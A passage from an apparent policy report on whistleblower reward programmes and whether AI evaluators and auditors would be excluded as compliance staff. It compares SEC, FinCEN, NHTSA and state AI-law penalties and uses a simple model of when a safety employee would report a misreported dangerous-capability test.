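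The 2010 proposal was much broader than the final rule. It would have excluded from rewards supervisors and anyone with legal, compliance, audit or governance responsibilities who heard about a violation and was expected to deal with it. It would also have excluded anyone else who learned of a violation through the company's compliance processes. Both exclusions would have ended if the company acted in bad faith or failed to tell the SEC within a "reasonable time".

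The SEC received more than 240 individual comment letters and about 1,300 form letters on the proposed rules. Some critics argued that Congress had listed the people who could not receive awards and that the SEC had no power to add others. The SEC answered that Congress had not defined "independent knowledge" and had authorised the agency to write rules to carry out the law.

Commenters who opposed the proposal, including the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it would exclude many of the people best placed to know about misconduct. They argued that companies' internal processes did not deserve so much deference and that compliance staff could face retaliation themselves, especially when senior managers were involved. They also thought the exceptions were so unclear that potential whistleblowers would not risk reporting.

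Many companies and their lawyers wanted broader exclusions. Some asked the SEC to also exclude staff in operations, finance, technology, credit and risk. Others wanted no exceptions to the exclusions, so that compliance staff would always have to use internal channels.

The SEC settled on a narrower exclusion for "core" compliance people and processes. It dropped ordinary supervisors from the exclusion and replaced the "reasonable time" with 120 days. The fixed period addressed the complaint about vagueness but made the rule less flexible. In 2010 the SEC had said that a reasonable time might be almost immediate for an ongoing fraud that posed a substantial risk of harm to investors. The injury exception now lets some excluded staff qualify for a reward without waiting 120 days, but only if they can show that financial harm is likely.

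The case for giving a company time to investigate is strongest when the misconduct is over and the evidence is safe. It is much weaker when the company is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because the harm may begin before the investigation ends.

### Awards the SEC has paid

Some compliance and audit staff have received awards despite the exclusion. The first award went to an employee who reported wrongdoing to a supervisor and others, then told the SEC after the company took no action within 120 days (SEC, 2014). The second went to a compliance officer who reported after managers learned of impending harm to investors and failed to prevent it (SEC, 2015).

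The SEC (2020) announced an award in March 2020 to a whistleblower who had waited 120 days and "suffered unique hardships as a result" of trying to work within the company's compliance structure. That December, the SEC (2020) announced another to one with audit duties who had reason to believe the company would impede the investigation.

Alston & Bird (2021) reported that a later SEC order gave awards to three people in compliance roles at the same company. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *After Reporting Internally, Whistleblower Goes to SEC and Receives $9 Million Award* (2023) describes a whistleblower who told a supervisor and then waited before going to the SEC. In another 2023 order, the SEC noted in a footnote that a claimant with a compliance role had met the 120-day exception.

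The most recent case involved a chief compliance officer who had promptly alerted the SEC to an ongoing investment scheme, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026). The SEC granted the maximum award of 30%, so a person who needs an exception can still receive the maximum. It made no immediate payment because it had not yet collected any sanctions.

| Date | Award | Exception |
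|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | More than $300,000 | 120 days |
| April 2015 | $1.4–1.6 million | Financial injury |
| March 2020 | $450,000 | 120 days |
| December 2020 | More than $300,000 | Impeding an investigation |
| August 2021 | Awards to three people | 120 days |
| July 2023 | More than $9 million | 120 days |
| 2023 | About $1.5 million | 120 days |
| June 2026 | 30% of the sanctions collected | Financial injury |

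There may be more such awards than these ten, since the SEC removes many personal details from its orders. Seven of the ten depended on the 120-day exception.

Awards to compliance and audit staff were rare in the programme's first decade. By December 2020 the SEC had paid more than $731 million to 124 people. Four of them had compliance or audit duties, and together they received about $2.5 million, roughly a third of one percent of the total. These figures do not show how many others the rule excluded, because some may never have reported or applied.

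### Whether evaluators count as compliance staff

Neither the rule nor the SEC's 2011 explanation of it mentions people who test products, and the 2022 orders did not involve anything like model evaluation. Whether the exclusion covers AI evaluators therefore appears to be an open question. Even if the SEC answered it in an award order, redactions might prevent evaluators at other companies from recognising that the decision applied to them.

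The rule can reasonably be read to exclude evaluators. The SEC looks at what people do, and an evaluator who tests a model against the thresholds in a safety framework is checking whether the company's own rules allow its release, which resembles an internal audit. She also often learns of a problem before the managers who would have to deal with it, so she is well placed to report it to the SEC before they can act, which is the front running that worried the agency.

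The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (11 March 2022) supports this reading. One claimant's duties included helping an employer meet the deadlines for reports that a federal statute required. The SEC excluded the information this claimant submitted because the claimant had obtained it for that purpose. AI developers now have legal reporting duties under California and EU law. If an evaluator mainly produces results so that her company can meet those duties, her job begins to resemble this claimant's. However, the order is a weak precedent for borderline cases because the claimant was a compliance officer and did not dispute being one.

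One argument against excluding evaluators is that their "principal duties" are not compliance or audit. Most evaluators test what a model can do, much as crash-test engineers test what happens to a car in a collision. Their results may help the company comply with the law, but so do the results of many other engineering tests, and the engineers who run them are not all considered compliance staff. Another argument is that the SEC described the processes it wanted to protect as dealing with potential non-compliance with the law, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation.

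The rule's history is another reason not to treat every evaluator as compliance staff. Commenters asked the SEC to exclude technology and risk staff, but it declined to create "expansive new exclusions for broad categories of company personnel". Treating all evaluators as compliance staff would introduce much of what the SEC rejected.

The second reading is stronger for evaluators who mainly run capability tests and for most red-teamers. An internal auditor who checks whether teams followed the safety framework is probably excluded, at least if the framework is part of how the company complies with the law. For monitoring staff, the answer may depend on what they monitor. Watching for users trying to misuse a model is close to security work, while watching for breaches of the company's legal duties is compliance work. A company could make exclusion more likely by moving its evaluators into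 the compliance department and rewriting their job descriptions, although the SEC should still look at the work itself.

The test is slightly different for outside evaluators. The exclusion covers anyone "associated" with a firm hired for compliance or internal audit functions, whatever their own principal duties. In the November 2022 order, the SEC rejected a claimant's arguments that he or she was an independent contractor and had learned some of the information before clients formally engaged the firm. It also held that the claimant's job title was not decisive. A contractor at a firm that audits compliance with an AI law would probably be excluded too.

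A firm hired only to measure a model's capabilities has a good argument that it does not perform compliance functions. In 2011 the SEC refused commenters' requests to exclude outside consultants more generally, including those who advise on risk. But evaluators who look into an incident could fall under the separate exclusion for firms hired to investigate possible violations of law. An inquiry into how an AI agent broke into another company's systems might count as such an investigation, depending on what their client asked the evaluators to find out.

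### What the evaluator could do

The error that the evaluator found in her company's draft report must first have a plausible connection to a violation of the federal securities laws. A breach of SB 53 or of the company's safety framework would not be enough by itself. The SEC accepts information about a possible violation that "has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur", so she doesn't need to wait for publication or prove her case.

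The false test result could provide that connection if the company used it to reassure investors, for example while raising money. The company would not have to be listed on a stock exchange, because the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales. If investors had no reason to care about the result, her report probably could not lead to an SEC award.

Suppose there is a plausible securities violation. If the SEC does not regard her as compliance staff, she can report now and remain eligible for an award. If it does, the 120-day waiting period began when she told her manager, ten days before the planned release, and ends 110 days after the release.

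She could try to use the injury exception before then. Taking the problem to someone more senior would help her show later that responsible managers knew and did nothing. She would also need to identify the financial injury. If the company planned to sell shares the following month based on the report, she could point to the investors who were about to buy them. If her main concern was that the model might kill people, the exception would not cover it.

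Because her status is uncertain, it is hard to decide when to report to the SEC. An ordinary employee does best to report within 120 days, while a compliance employee without another exception must wait 120 days to qualify for an award. Waiting is usually the safer way to protect an award, since an ordinary employee who misses the 120-day deadline loses some advantages but can still qualify. But while she waits, she has no Dodd-Frank protection, and investors have months to rely on the false statement before the SEC learns of it.

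## How other reward programmes treat compliance and audit staff

The SEC's exclusion of compliance and audit staff comes from the agency's own rules, not from the Dodd-Frank Act, and other American programmes vary. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, and the Justice Department's corporate pilot both follow the SEC closely. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has proposed to make these staff wait but would not otherwise exclude them. The False Claims Act and the car-safety programme of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) have no exclusion for them.

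| Programme | Legal basis | Compliance and audit staff | Waiting period | Exceptions | Share paid | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Excluded, with exceptions | 120 days, usually from an internal report | Financial injury; impeding an investigation | 10–30% | Over $1 million |
| CFTC | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Excluded, with exceptions | As SEC | As SEC | 10–30% | Over $1 million |
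| Justice Department corporate pilot | Department policy, 2024 | Excluded, with exceptions | 120 days from an internal report | Similar to SEC | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, less above that | Over $1 million forfeited |
| FinCEN (proposed) | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, amended in 2022 | Eligible after waiting | 120 days from obtaining the information | None | 10–30% | Over $1 million |
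| NHTSA | Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act, 2015 | Eligible | None, but usually an internal report first | No internal report needed if the employee expects retaliation or thinks the company knows | 10–30% | Over $1 million |
| False Claims Act | Act of 1863, as amended | Eligible | None | Not needed | Usually 15–30% | None |

### Programmes that follow the SEC

The CFTC's exclusion uses nearly the same words as the SEC's. The CFTC's recent changes concern the size of awards. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since October 2026, that normally gives whistleblowers the full 30% of the money the CFTC collects if the total is no more than about $16.66 million. The CFTC expects this to cover about 82% of successful claims.

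The presumption does not apply to someone who "unreasonably" delayed a report. It would be strange for the CFTC to count the 120 days against a compliance officer when its own rule required her to wait, but she could lose the presumption if she waited much longer.

The Justice Department started a pilot programme in August 2024 to reward tips about certain corporate crimes. It pays awards from forfeited assets, and nobody is entitled to one. Congress had given the department no instructions about compliance staff, but officials chose to adopt an exclusion like the SEC's.

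In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced another programme, for fraud, which will pay an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges (*Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud*, 2026). Under the older programmes, a whistleblower has to wait to be paid until the government has collected money.

### Suing on the government's behalf

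Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue someone who has defrauded the federal government. The whistleblower files the case under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. She usually gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over the case, and 25–30% if it doesn't.

The False Claims Act does not exclude compliance or audit staff or make them wait before suing. Suppose the evaluator's company sold its model to a federal agency and used the false test result to win the contract. She could sue straight away, but would have to show that the company knew the result was false, or was reckless about it, and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Act generally bars a second whistleblower from suing over the same facts, so she could lose her chance to sue if she waited four months, as SEC whistleblowers in compliance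 jobs must.

### A statute that mentions job duties

In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a violation to the Treasury, the Justice Department or their own employer, "including as part of the job duties". FinCEN, which enforces the rules against money laundering, repeats this definition in its proposed rule to implement the reward programme, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026).

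The wording makes sense for money laundering, where many violations are failures of compliance. Banks have to run monitoring systems and report suspicious transactions, and most of the people who know when a bank has stopped doing so are the staff who run those systems. Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026) gives the example of a compliance officer who warns repeatedly that the bank is not filing required reports, and whose managers reply that the customer is too profitable to disturb. If the law excluded her, regulators would lose one of their best sources. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since few other people would know that a company had misreported a dangerous-capability test.

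Congress barred employees of regulators and law enforcement agencies from claiming awards for information they acquired in the normal course of their duties. It put no such limit on private employees.

The programme would still cover only a small part of what AI safety staff see. It applies to violations of the money-laundering rules and of three statutes behind American economic sanctions. One of these statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is also the basis for rules on investing in sensitive technology abroad and on giving certain countries access to Americans' bulk personal data. Smuggling AI chips would normally violate the Export Control Reform Act, which the programme does not cover. None of the laws it covers addresses dangerous model capabilities.

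A monitoring analyst might discover that one of her company's large customers is a front for a business under sanctions. If managers kept serving the customer after she told them, she could have a strong tip for FinCEN.

### Who would have to wait

FinCEN would require some people to wait at least 120 calendar days before giving it their information, or lose the award. They are:

- people who obtained the information because they were an officer, director, trustee or partner;
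- people who learned it in connection with an organisation's processes for identifying, reporting and addressing possible violations of law;
- employees who obtained it because their principal duties involve audit or compliance;
- people who obtained it because they worked for, or were associated with, a firm hired to perform audit or compliance functions.

Law firms' summaries differ on how strict this is. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Help Save the AML Whistleblower Program* (2026) says the proposal would "disqualify" corporate compliance officers, but they would remain eligible if they waited. Mayer Brown (2026) includes people who perform "internal-control functions" among those who must wait. The waiting provision does not use those words, but many such people would have to wait anyway because they learn of violations through the company's processes for finding them.

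The wording about processes could make FinCEN's waiting period apply to more people than the SEC's exclusion, because the SEC applies similar words only to officers, directors, trustees and partners, while FinCEN's draft, read literally, applies them to anyone. The monitoring analyst would probably have to wait even if her title were "engineer" and the SEC would not regard her as compliance staff. She could argue for a narrower reading because the provision's heading refers to information from "internal audit and compliance programs", but relying on that argument to report early would be risky.

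FinCEN's draft rules would also make officers wait to claim an award for wrongdoing they discovered themselves, if they obtained the information because of their position. The SEC lets officers claim at once in such cases.

FinCEN's draft is more generous than the SEC's rule to people who hear about a violation from a colleague in compliance. Someone who got information from an excluded person would lose eligibility because of that source only if the source was excluded as a lawyer or for obtaining the information criminally. If the monitoring analyst told an engineer about the sanctioned customer outside the company's process for handling violations, the engineer could go to FinCEN immediately and remain eligible, though the analyst would still have to wait.

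### When the 120 days begin

FinCEN says the waiting period would give companies "that invest in strong internal audit and compliance programs the opportunity to benefit". They could use the time to investigate the matter, correct it and perhaps disclose it to the government. But the period would begin when the employee obtained the information, and she would not have to tell the company anything.

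Suppose a compliance officer finds a violation on 1 March that nobody else at the company knows about, and tells her supervisor on 1 April. Under the SEC's rule, her 120 days end on 30 July. Under FinCEN's, they would end on 29 June. If she told nobody, the SEC's period would never begin, while FinCEN's would still end on 29 June. The company would then have had no chance to do any of the things FinCEN gives as the reason for the wait.

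SIFMA, the American securities industry's main trade group, objects to this in its comment *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*. It wants terms like those of the SEC and CFTC, and a requirement to report internally. In its letter of 1 June, SIFMA (2026) also warned that the wait could discourage internal reporting and create conflict between insiders and their employers.

SIFMA has found a real flaw, but an employee who stayed silent would take a considerable risk. If the company discovered the violation some other way and disclosed it, her information would no longer be new to the government. An employee who reported internally could still get credit when the company passed her information on. FinCEN would also use the date of her internal report as the date she came forward, so a colleague who went to the government while she waited would not get ahead of her.

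FinCEN's proposed rule would spare compliance staff the clash between the SEC's two 120-day rules, because an employee would keep her place in line if she reported to FinCEN within a "reasonable time". FinCEN has promised guidance on what this means for people who must wait before reporting. If it finalised the rule without that guidance, they would have to guess how soon after day 120 to report.

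FinCEN's proposed award rules would give compliance and audit staff less reason to report internally. When setting an award, FinCEN would normally consider whether the whistleblower had used the company's internal channels. But it proposes to pay the full 30% of collected sanctions in most cases where that comes to $15 million or less, meaning sanctions of up to $50 million. In those cases it would not have to consider internal reporting, although it could pay less to someone who had undermined the company's compliance programme.

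Cooley's *FinCEN Proposes New Rules for AML Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026) points out that the 120-day waiting period would give companies an incentive to disclose violations themselves. This is probably true of violations they know about, because a company that knew its compliance staff could soon claim a reward would have good reason to act on what those staff reported.

### Emergencies during the wait

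Unlike the SEC's rule, the draft has no exceptions to the waiting period. A compliance officer who learned that her bank was about to move money for a terrorist group would lose her award by telling FinCEN before the 120 days had passed.

In its questions to the public, FinCEN asks whether compliance staff and other insiders should "still be eligible" if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the financial system or to national security, or that the company is impeding an investigation. The question is confusing because it implies that the draft excludes these people, when the draft only makes them wait. Such exceptions would make most sense as a way to let them report early.

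An exception for national security would help AI safety staff more than the SEC's exception for financial injury. The analyst with the sanctioned customer might be able to use it if the customer developed weapons.

The draft may leave a way around the 120-day wait. The wait applies to giving information "to FinCEN", but a whistleblower may also start with the Justice Department or another part of the Treasury and send the same information to FinCEN later. Read literally, the draft would let a compliance officer alert prosecutors on the first day, go to FinCEN on day 121 and still qualify for an award. FinCEN probably did not intend this, since the company would lose its time to investigate. FinCEN would have discretion over who was eligible, so she could not count on being paid.

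Lawyers at Constantine Cannon commented on the proposal, asking FinCEN to clarify who has to wait and to let some of those people report sooner. They also asked it to state that employees remain eligible if their internal report leads the company to uncover violations and report them itself.

### Whether FinCEN can impose the wait

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that Congress never authorised FinCEN to restrict compliance officers. The firm relies on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, sent FinCEN a 76-page comment on the proposal in April.

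Critics made a similar argument against the SEC's exclusion in 2010, but it is stronger here because Congress wrote that FinCEN "shall" pay eligible whistleblowers and expressly defined whistleblowers to include people who report as part of their job. But the statute also lets FinCEN decide "whether, to whom, or in what amount to make awards", and a delay is easier to defend than an exclusion because compliance staff can still be paid. Even so, a court might ask why an employee who reports an ongoing crime on day 50 should get nothing when Congress set no waiting period.

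### Tips now, payment later

FinCEN had not issued a final rule by late November 2026, so any of the terms described above could still change. Comments on the April proposal closed on 1 June, but it was still the only rulemaking listed in FinCEN's *Program Updates*. FinCEN already accepts tips, but Legal 500 reports that the agency will not process or pay awards until the rule is final.

Subject to Inquiry's *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026) describes a $300 million revolving fund for awards under FinCEN's whistleblower programme. Few people have used the programme so far. FinCEN received an average of about 87 original tips a year from 2021 to 2024. It thinks the number of whistleblowers could at least double soon after the rule takes effect, and it expects about 15 applications for awards a year.

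A compliance officer who finds a violation now therefore has to decide when to report it to FinCEN without knowing the final terms. FinCEN says that people who sent it tips before the rule takes effect would not have to send them again, but it does not say whether the 120-day wait would apply to them. If she wants to protect a possible award, the cautious course is to tell her employer now and FinCEN after 120 days, but that delay could do a lot of harm if people are in danger in the meantime.

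### Paying an engineer who reported a danger

NHTSA's programme is the nearest precedent for rewarding AI safety staff who report problems, because it rewards engineers for reporting physical danger. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can seek an award if they report a defect or a breach of a safety standard or the reporting rules. The problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, but nobody has to show that investors will lose money.

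The US motor vehicle safety whistleblower statute does not exclude compliance or audit staff. If the company has an internal channel that protects employees from retaliation, a whistleblower must normally use it first, unless she reasonably expects retaliation anyway or reasonably believes the company already knows about the problem. After reporting internally, she can go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the next day, so the company gets notice but no guaranteed period to deal with the problem. If a similar rule applied to AI companies, an evaluator with ten days left before a release could warn both her manager and the government before the model came out.

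In November 2021 NHTSA made its first award, of more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. He had given the agency internal documents in 2016 and told it that Hyundai was not properly dealing with engines that could seize up or catch fire. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled allegations that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given NHTSA inaccurate information.

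The settlements were nominally worth $210 million, but the companies had to pay only $81 million of this in cash up front. The rest consisted of safety spending, plus penalties that NHTSA would collect only if the companies broke the agreements. Kim received 30% of the $81 million, the maximum share.

Kim waited about five years for the money. Hyundai had dismissed him in 2016, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. He could not have known then that he would receive an award large enough to compensate most people for five years without a salary. NHTSA paid him under the statute alone and did not finish its programme's rules until December 2024, whereas FinCEN is holding back all awards until its own rule is final.

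The programme could pay Kim because American law already penalised what Hyundai was accused of. A carmaker that learns of a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and recall the vehicles, even if they meet every specific safety standard. An engineer can therefore earn a reward by reporting a danger that no standard covers. AI developers have no general duty to recall a dangerous model, so an evaluator usually could not earn a reward for reporting that kind of danger.

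## What a reward for reporting AI risks could be paid from

No American programme appears to pay people for reporting AI danger as such. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois set penalties but don't entitle whistleblowers to a share, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would only ban retaliation. Reformers have mostly asked for protection too, and AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) does not include rewards among the seven areas of law it covers. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has invited workers at AI companies to send her confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct. A summary on Mondaq lists the laws these complaints could help her enforce but doesn't mention payment.

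An exclusion rule affects safety staff today only where an AI problem is also a violation that an existing reward programme covers, such as securities fraud, fraud on the government or a breach of sanctions. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would create a reward programme for reporting export control violations, modelled on the SEC's, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

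Even securities enforcement has produced little so far. The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 to target fraud involving AI and other new technologies, but Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) counted only one AI-related fraud case under the agency's current leadership as of March 2026.

Safety staff could also report their own contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from contacting the agency, and Sayidali and colleagues note that merely imposing a silencing agreement violates the rule. One case in fiscal 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty, on which a 10–30% reward would be $1.8 million to $5.4 million. An evaluator who reported such an agreement would have a good argument that the exclusion didn't apply, because she learned of it by being hired, not through compliance work. But Debevoise says the SEC now gives these cases less priority.

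### A violation, a penalty and a collector

A percentage reward depends on a rule that someone has broken, a penalty for breaking it, and an authority that collects the penalty and may pay part of it out. California's SB 53 supplies some of this. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists four grounds for a penalty:

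- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the company's own safety framework.

The evaluator's case could fall under the second. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Her warning to her manager would make that defence harder to use.

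But the company has not published the report yet. If she told the Attorney General now, and his office persuaded the company with a phone call to correct the draft, there would be no false statement and so no penalty for her to share in. This is a serious weakness of using percentage rewards to prevent disasters, because the whistleblower is paid only if the company ignores the warning.

She would also get nothing for reporting a dangerous model that the company had described honestly, if the company's framework allowed the release. The company writes that framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

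The last requirement for a reward is that whoever collects the penalties must be allowed to share them with the whistleblower. Only California's Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53. New York and Illinois also leave enforcement to their attorneys general and create no private right to sue, so a whistleblower could not bring her own case as she could under the False Claims Act. Each state's legislature would have to authorise a reward.

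### What the penalties would yield

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It penalises the same four failures as SB 53 but sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, as shown in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Illinois's SB 315 copies New York's penalty amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act allows much larger fines on companies that provide general-purpose models.

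The last two columns show what a whistleblower would get if these laws paid SEC-style shares of the maximum penalty, which none of them does.

| Law | Maximum penalty | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, each later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
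| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.5 million or more | €4.5 million or more |

The state penalties are small for this industry. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. According to LawAI, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to about 444 whistleblowers. That averages about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise the average. For a 30% share to reach $5 million, the penalty would have to be nearly $17 million.

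Legislators considered larger penalties but dropped them. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's law originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor of California vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

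Once a company's turnover passes €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover rather than €15 million. At a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, and even a tenth of that would be €60 million. Actual fines may be far lower. EU whistleblower law requires member states to protect people who report, but it doesn't require them to pay rewards.

### A threshold that one penalty cannot meet

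Most of the American programmes pay only when the penalty exceeds $1 million. If California copied that wording, a single SB 53 violation could never earn a reward, because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million. The same would be true of a first violation in New York or Illinois, where the maximum is also $1 million.

Several violations in one case might together meet the threshold. In the evaluator's case, the state might argue that the company had made a false statement, published a defective report and broken its own framework. It is unclear whether a court would treat one misreported test as three violations. A legislature that wanted to pay for such reports would do better to set a lower threshold or, like the False Claims Act, no threshold.

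### When reporting is worth the risk

A simple rule shows how the size of the penalty affects someone deciding whether to report. She reports if

p·s·F + m > q·L

where

- p is the chance that her report leads to a penalty from which the government pays her;
- s is her share of the penalty;
- F is the amount the government collects;
- m is the value in dollars that she places on preventing the harm;
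- q is the chance that reporting leads to retaliation;
- L is what she would lose if it did.

Suppose L is one year's pay at the Anthropic median for engineers, $557,000, q is 25% and p is 10%. Both probabilities are guesses, since nobody has measured either for AI companies. The expected loss, q·L, is $139,250. The table leaves out any minimum penalty.

| Penalty collected | Share | Expected reward | Value of m needed to report | Chance of payment at which the reward alone covers the loss |
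|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $10,000 | $129,250 | None |
| $1 million | 30% | $30,000 | $109,250 | 46% |
| $10 million | 10% | $100,000 | $39,250 | 14% |
| $10 million | 30% | $300,000 | Zero | 5% |

A 10% share of a $1 million penalty would not cover a whistleblower's expected loss, even if payment were certain. A 30% share of a $10 million penalty would cover it about twice over. The amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million would therefore also have cut any reward set as a share of that penalty by 90%.

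The results are sensitive to p. The SEC receives hundreds of tips for each person it rewards, and if p were 0.2%, even the best case in the table would be worth $6,000. An evaluator with a documented test result should have a much better chance than the average tipster, since many tipsters have nothing useful to report, but 10% could still be optimistic.

If she expected to lose two years' pay, the expected loss would be $278,500, nearly as much as the $300,000 expected reward. The rule also treats a 10% chance of $3 million as equal to $300,000 in hand, which someone with a mortgage and one income might reasonably refuse to do. She might also wait years for payment, as the Hyundai engineer did.

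Many people probably decide whether to report on moral grounds. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 cases. Someone who thinks a model could kill thousands may value preventing this at far more than a year's pay, and would report without a reward. Rewards make the most difference to people who care about the harm but can't quite afford to report it.

### What exclusion and delay change

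An exclusion rule sets s to zero, so the evaluator reports only if m exceeds $139,250, whatever the penalty. Under the $1 million penalty, exclusion costs her an expected $10,000 to $30,000, which would change few decisions. Under the $10 million penalty, it costs her $100,000 to $300,000. Copying the SEC's exclusion into a programme with SB 53's penalties would therefore do little harm at first, but the harm would grow if a legislature raised the penalties and kept the exclusion.

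Protection lowers the expected-loss side of the inequality. A ban on retaliation that companies obeyed would lower q, and a remedy that restored lost pay and equity would lower L. Cutting q from 25% to 10% would reduce her expected loss by $83,550, more than the whole expected reward from a $1 million penalty. This helps explain why reformers currently put protection first.

A waiting period doesn't change s but reduces m, because the harm may happen while she waits. Suppose reporting today would forfeit the reward, but reporting after 120 days would prevent only half as much harm. If the risk of retaliation is the same either way, she does better by waiting whenever the expected reward exceeds half of m.

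Suppose she values preventing the harm at $400,000. With no reward she would report today, since $400,000 is well above her expected loss. With an expected reward of $300,000 she gains more by waiting, because the reward plus half of the $400,000 comes to $500,000. The programme would then delay her warning by four months. With an expected reward of $10,000 she would still report today.

The more a programme pays, the more a waiting period without exceptions encourages staff to delay reporting. An exception for urgent danger would remove this incentive in the cases where delay matters most, but only if staff could tell in advance that they qualified.

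### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate tips from across the AI industry and reward the people who sent them. It could enforce domestic AI rules, controls on chip exports or an international agreement on AI. They suggest rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the sanctions similar to the SEC's 10–30%, or a larger share if the sanctions are too small for that to make up for the careers they risk.

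Beri and Baker draw on a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose, both of which are high in AI. They would also keep the reward below the penalty. If the reward were larger, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the penalty, collect the reward and share the profit.

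In Givati's model, false reports are a danger only if they succeed. A company that expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it, so the office would need enough staff to tell good tips from bad. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. They also want the office to take anonymous tips and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. The evaluator could use that advice, since she has ten days to work out whether a misreported test breaks any law.

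One suggestion is that auditors could receive a smaller share of the proposed rewards than other whistleblowers, or even none. Auditors may already have strong incentives to find and report wrongdoing, so the full reward might be excessive for them.

An auditor's employer already pays her to look for violations, so a reward needn't pay her for the search. But her salary doesn't compensate her for going to the government after her managers have rejected her findings. In the decision rule, that salary is part of L, the amount she stands to lose. A smaller reward makes sense for an auditor whose employer welcomes her reports, but such an auditor is unlikely to need the office's help.

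The office would also need rules to enforce. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring government approval for frontier models, and recommends federal rewards and stronger protection for employees of AI companies. Under an approval system, releasing a model without approval would be a violation that an employee could report. Beri and Baker advise introducing rewards gradually, partly because companies might cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits.

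From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors each year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this requirement the first of its kind in the country. If Illinois later created a reward programme and copied the SEC's exclusion of auditors, the auditors that the state requires companies to hire would be ineligible for rewards for reporting violations.

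Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025). They describe it as more theoretical than their own.

### Paying a fixed sum

A government could pay a fixed sum for a verified report of serious danger, so that the reward would not depend on a penalty. The chance of payment should then be higher, because the office would have to confirm the danger but not win a case. If that chance were 50%, a payment of $278,500 would cover the evaluator's expected loss. She could also collect it if her warning led the company to correct its report in time.

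The industry could fund the rewards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the law. This levy does not currently cover rewards, so the legislature would have to extend it. Ten rewards of $278,500 a year would cost about $2.8 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

Companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws even when no law has been broken. *AI Safety Bounties* proposes doing the same for dangerous behaviour in powerful AI systems and estimates that testing a new programme would cost $50,000 to $500,000. Such bounties suit outside researchers better than staff, because a company has little reason to pay its evaluators extra for results it already employs them to produce, and even less reason to pay them for taking those results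 to the government.

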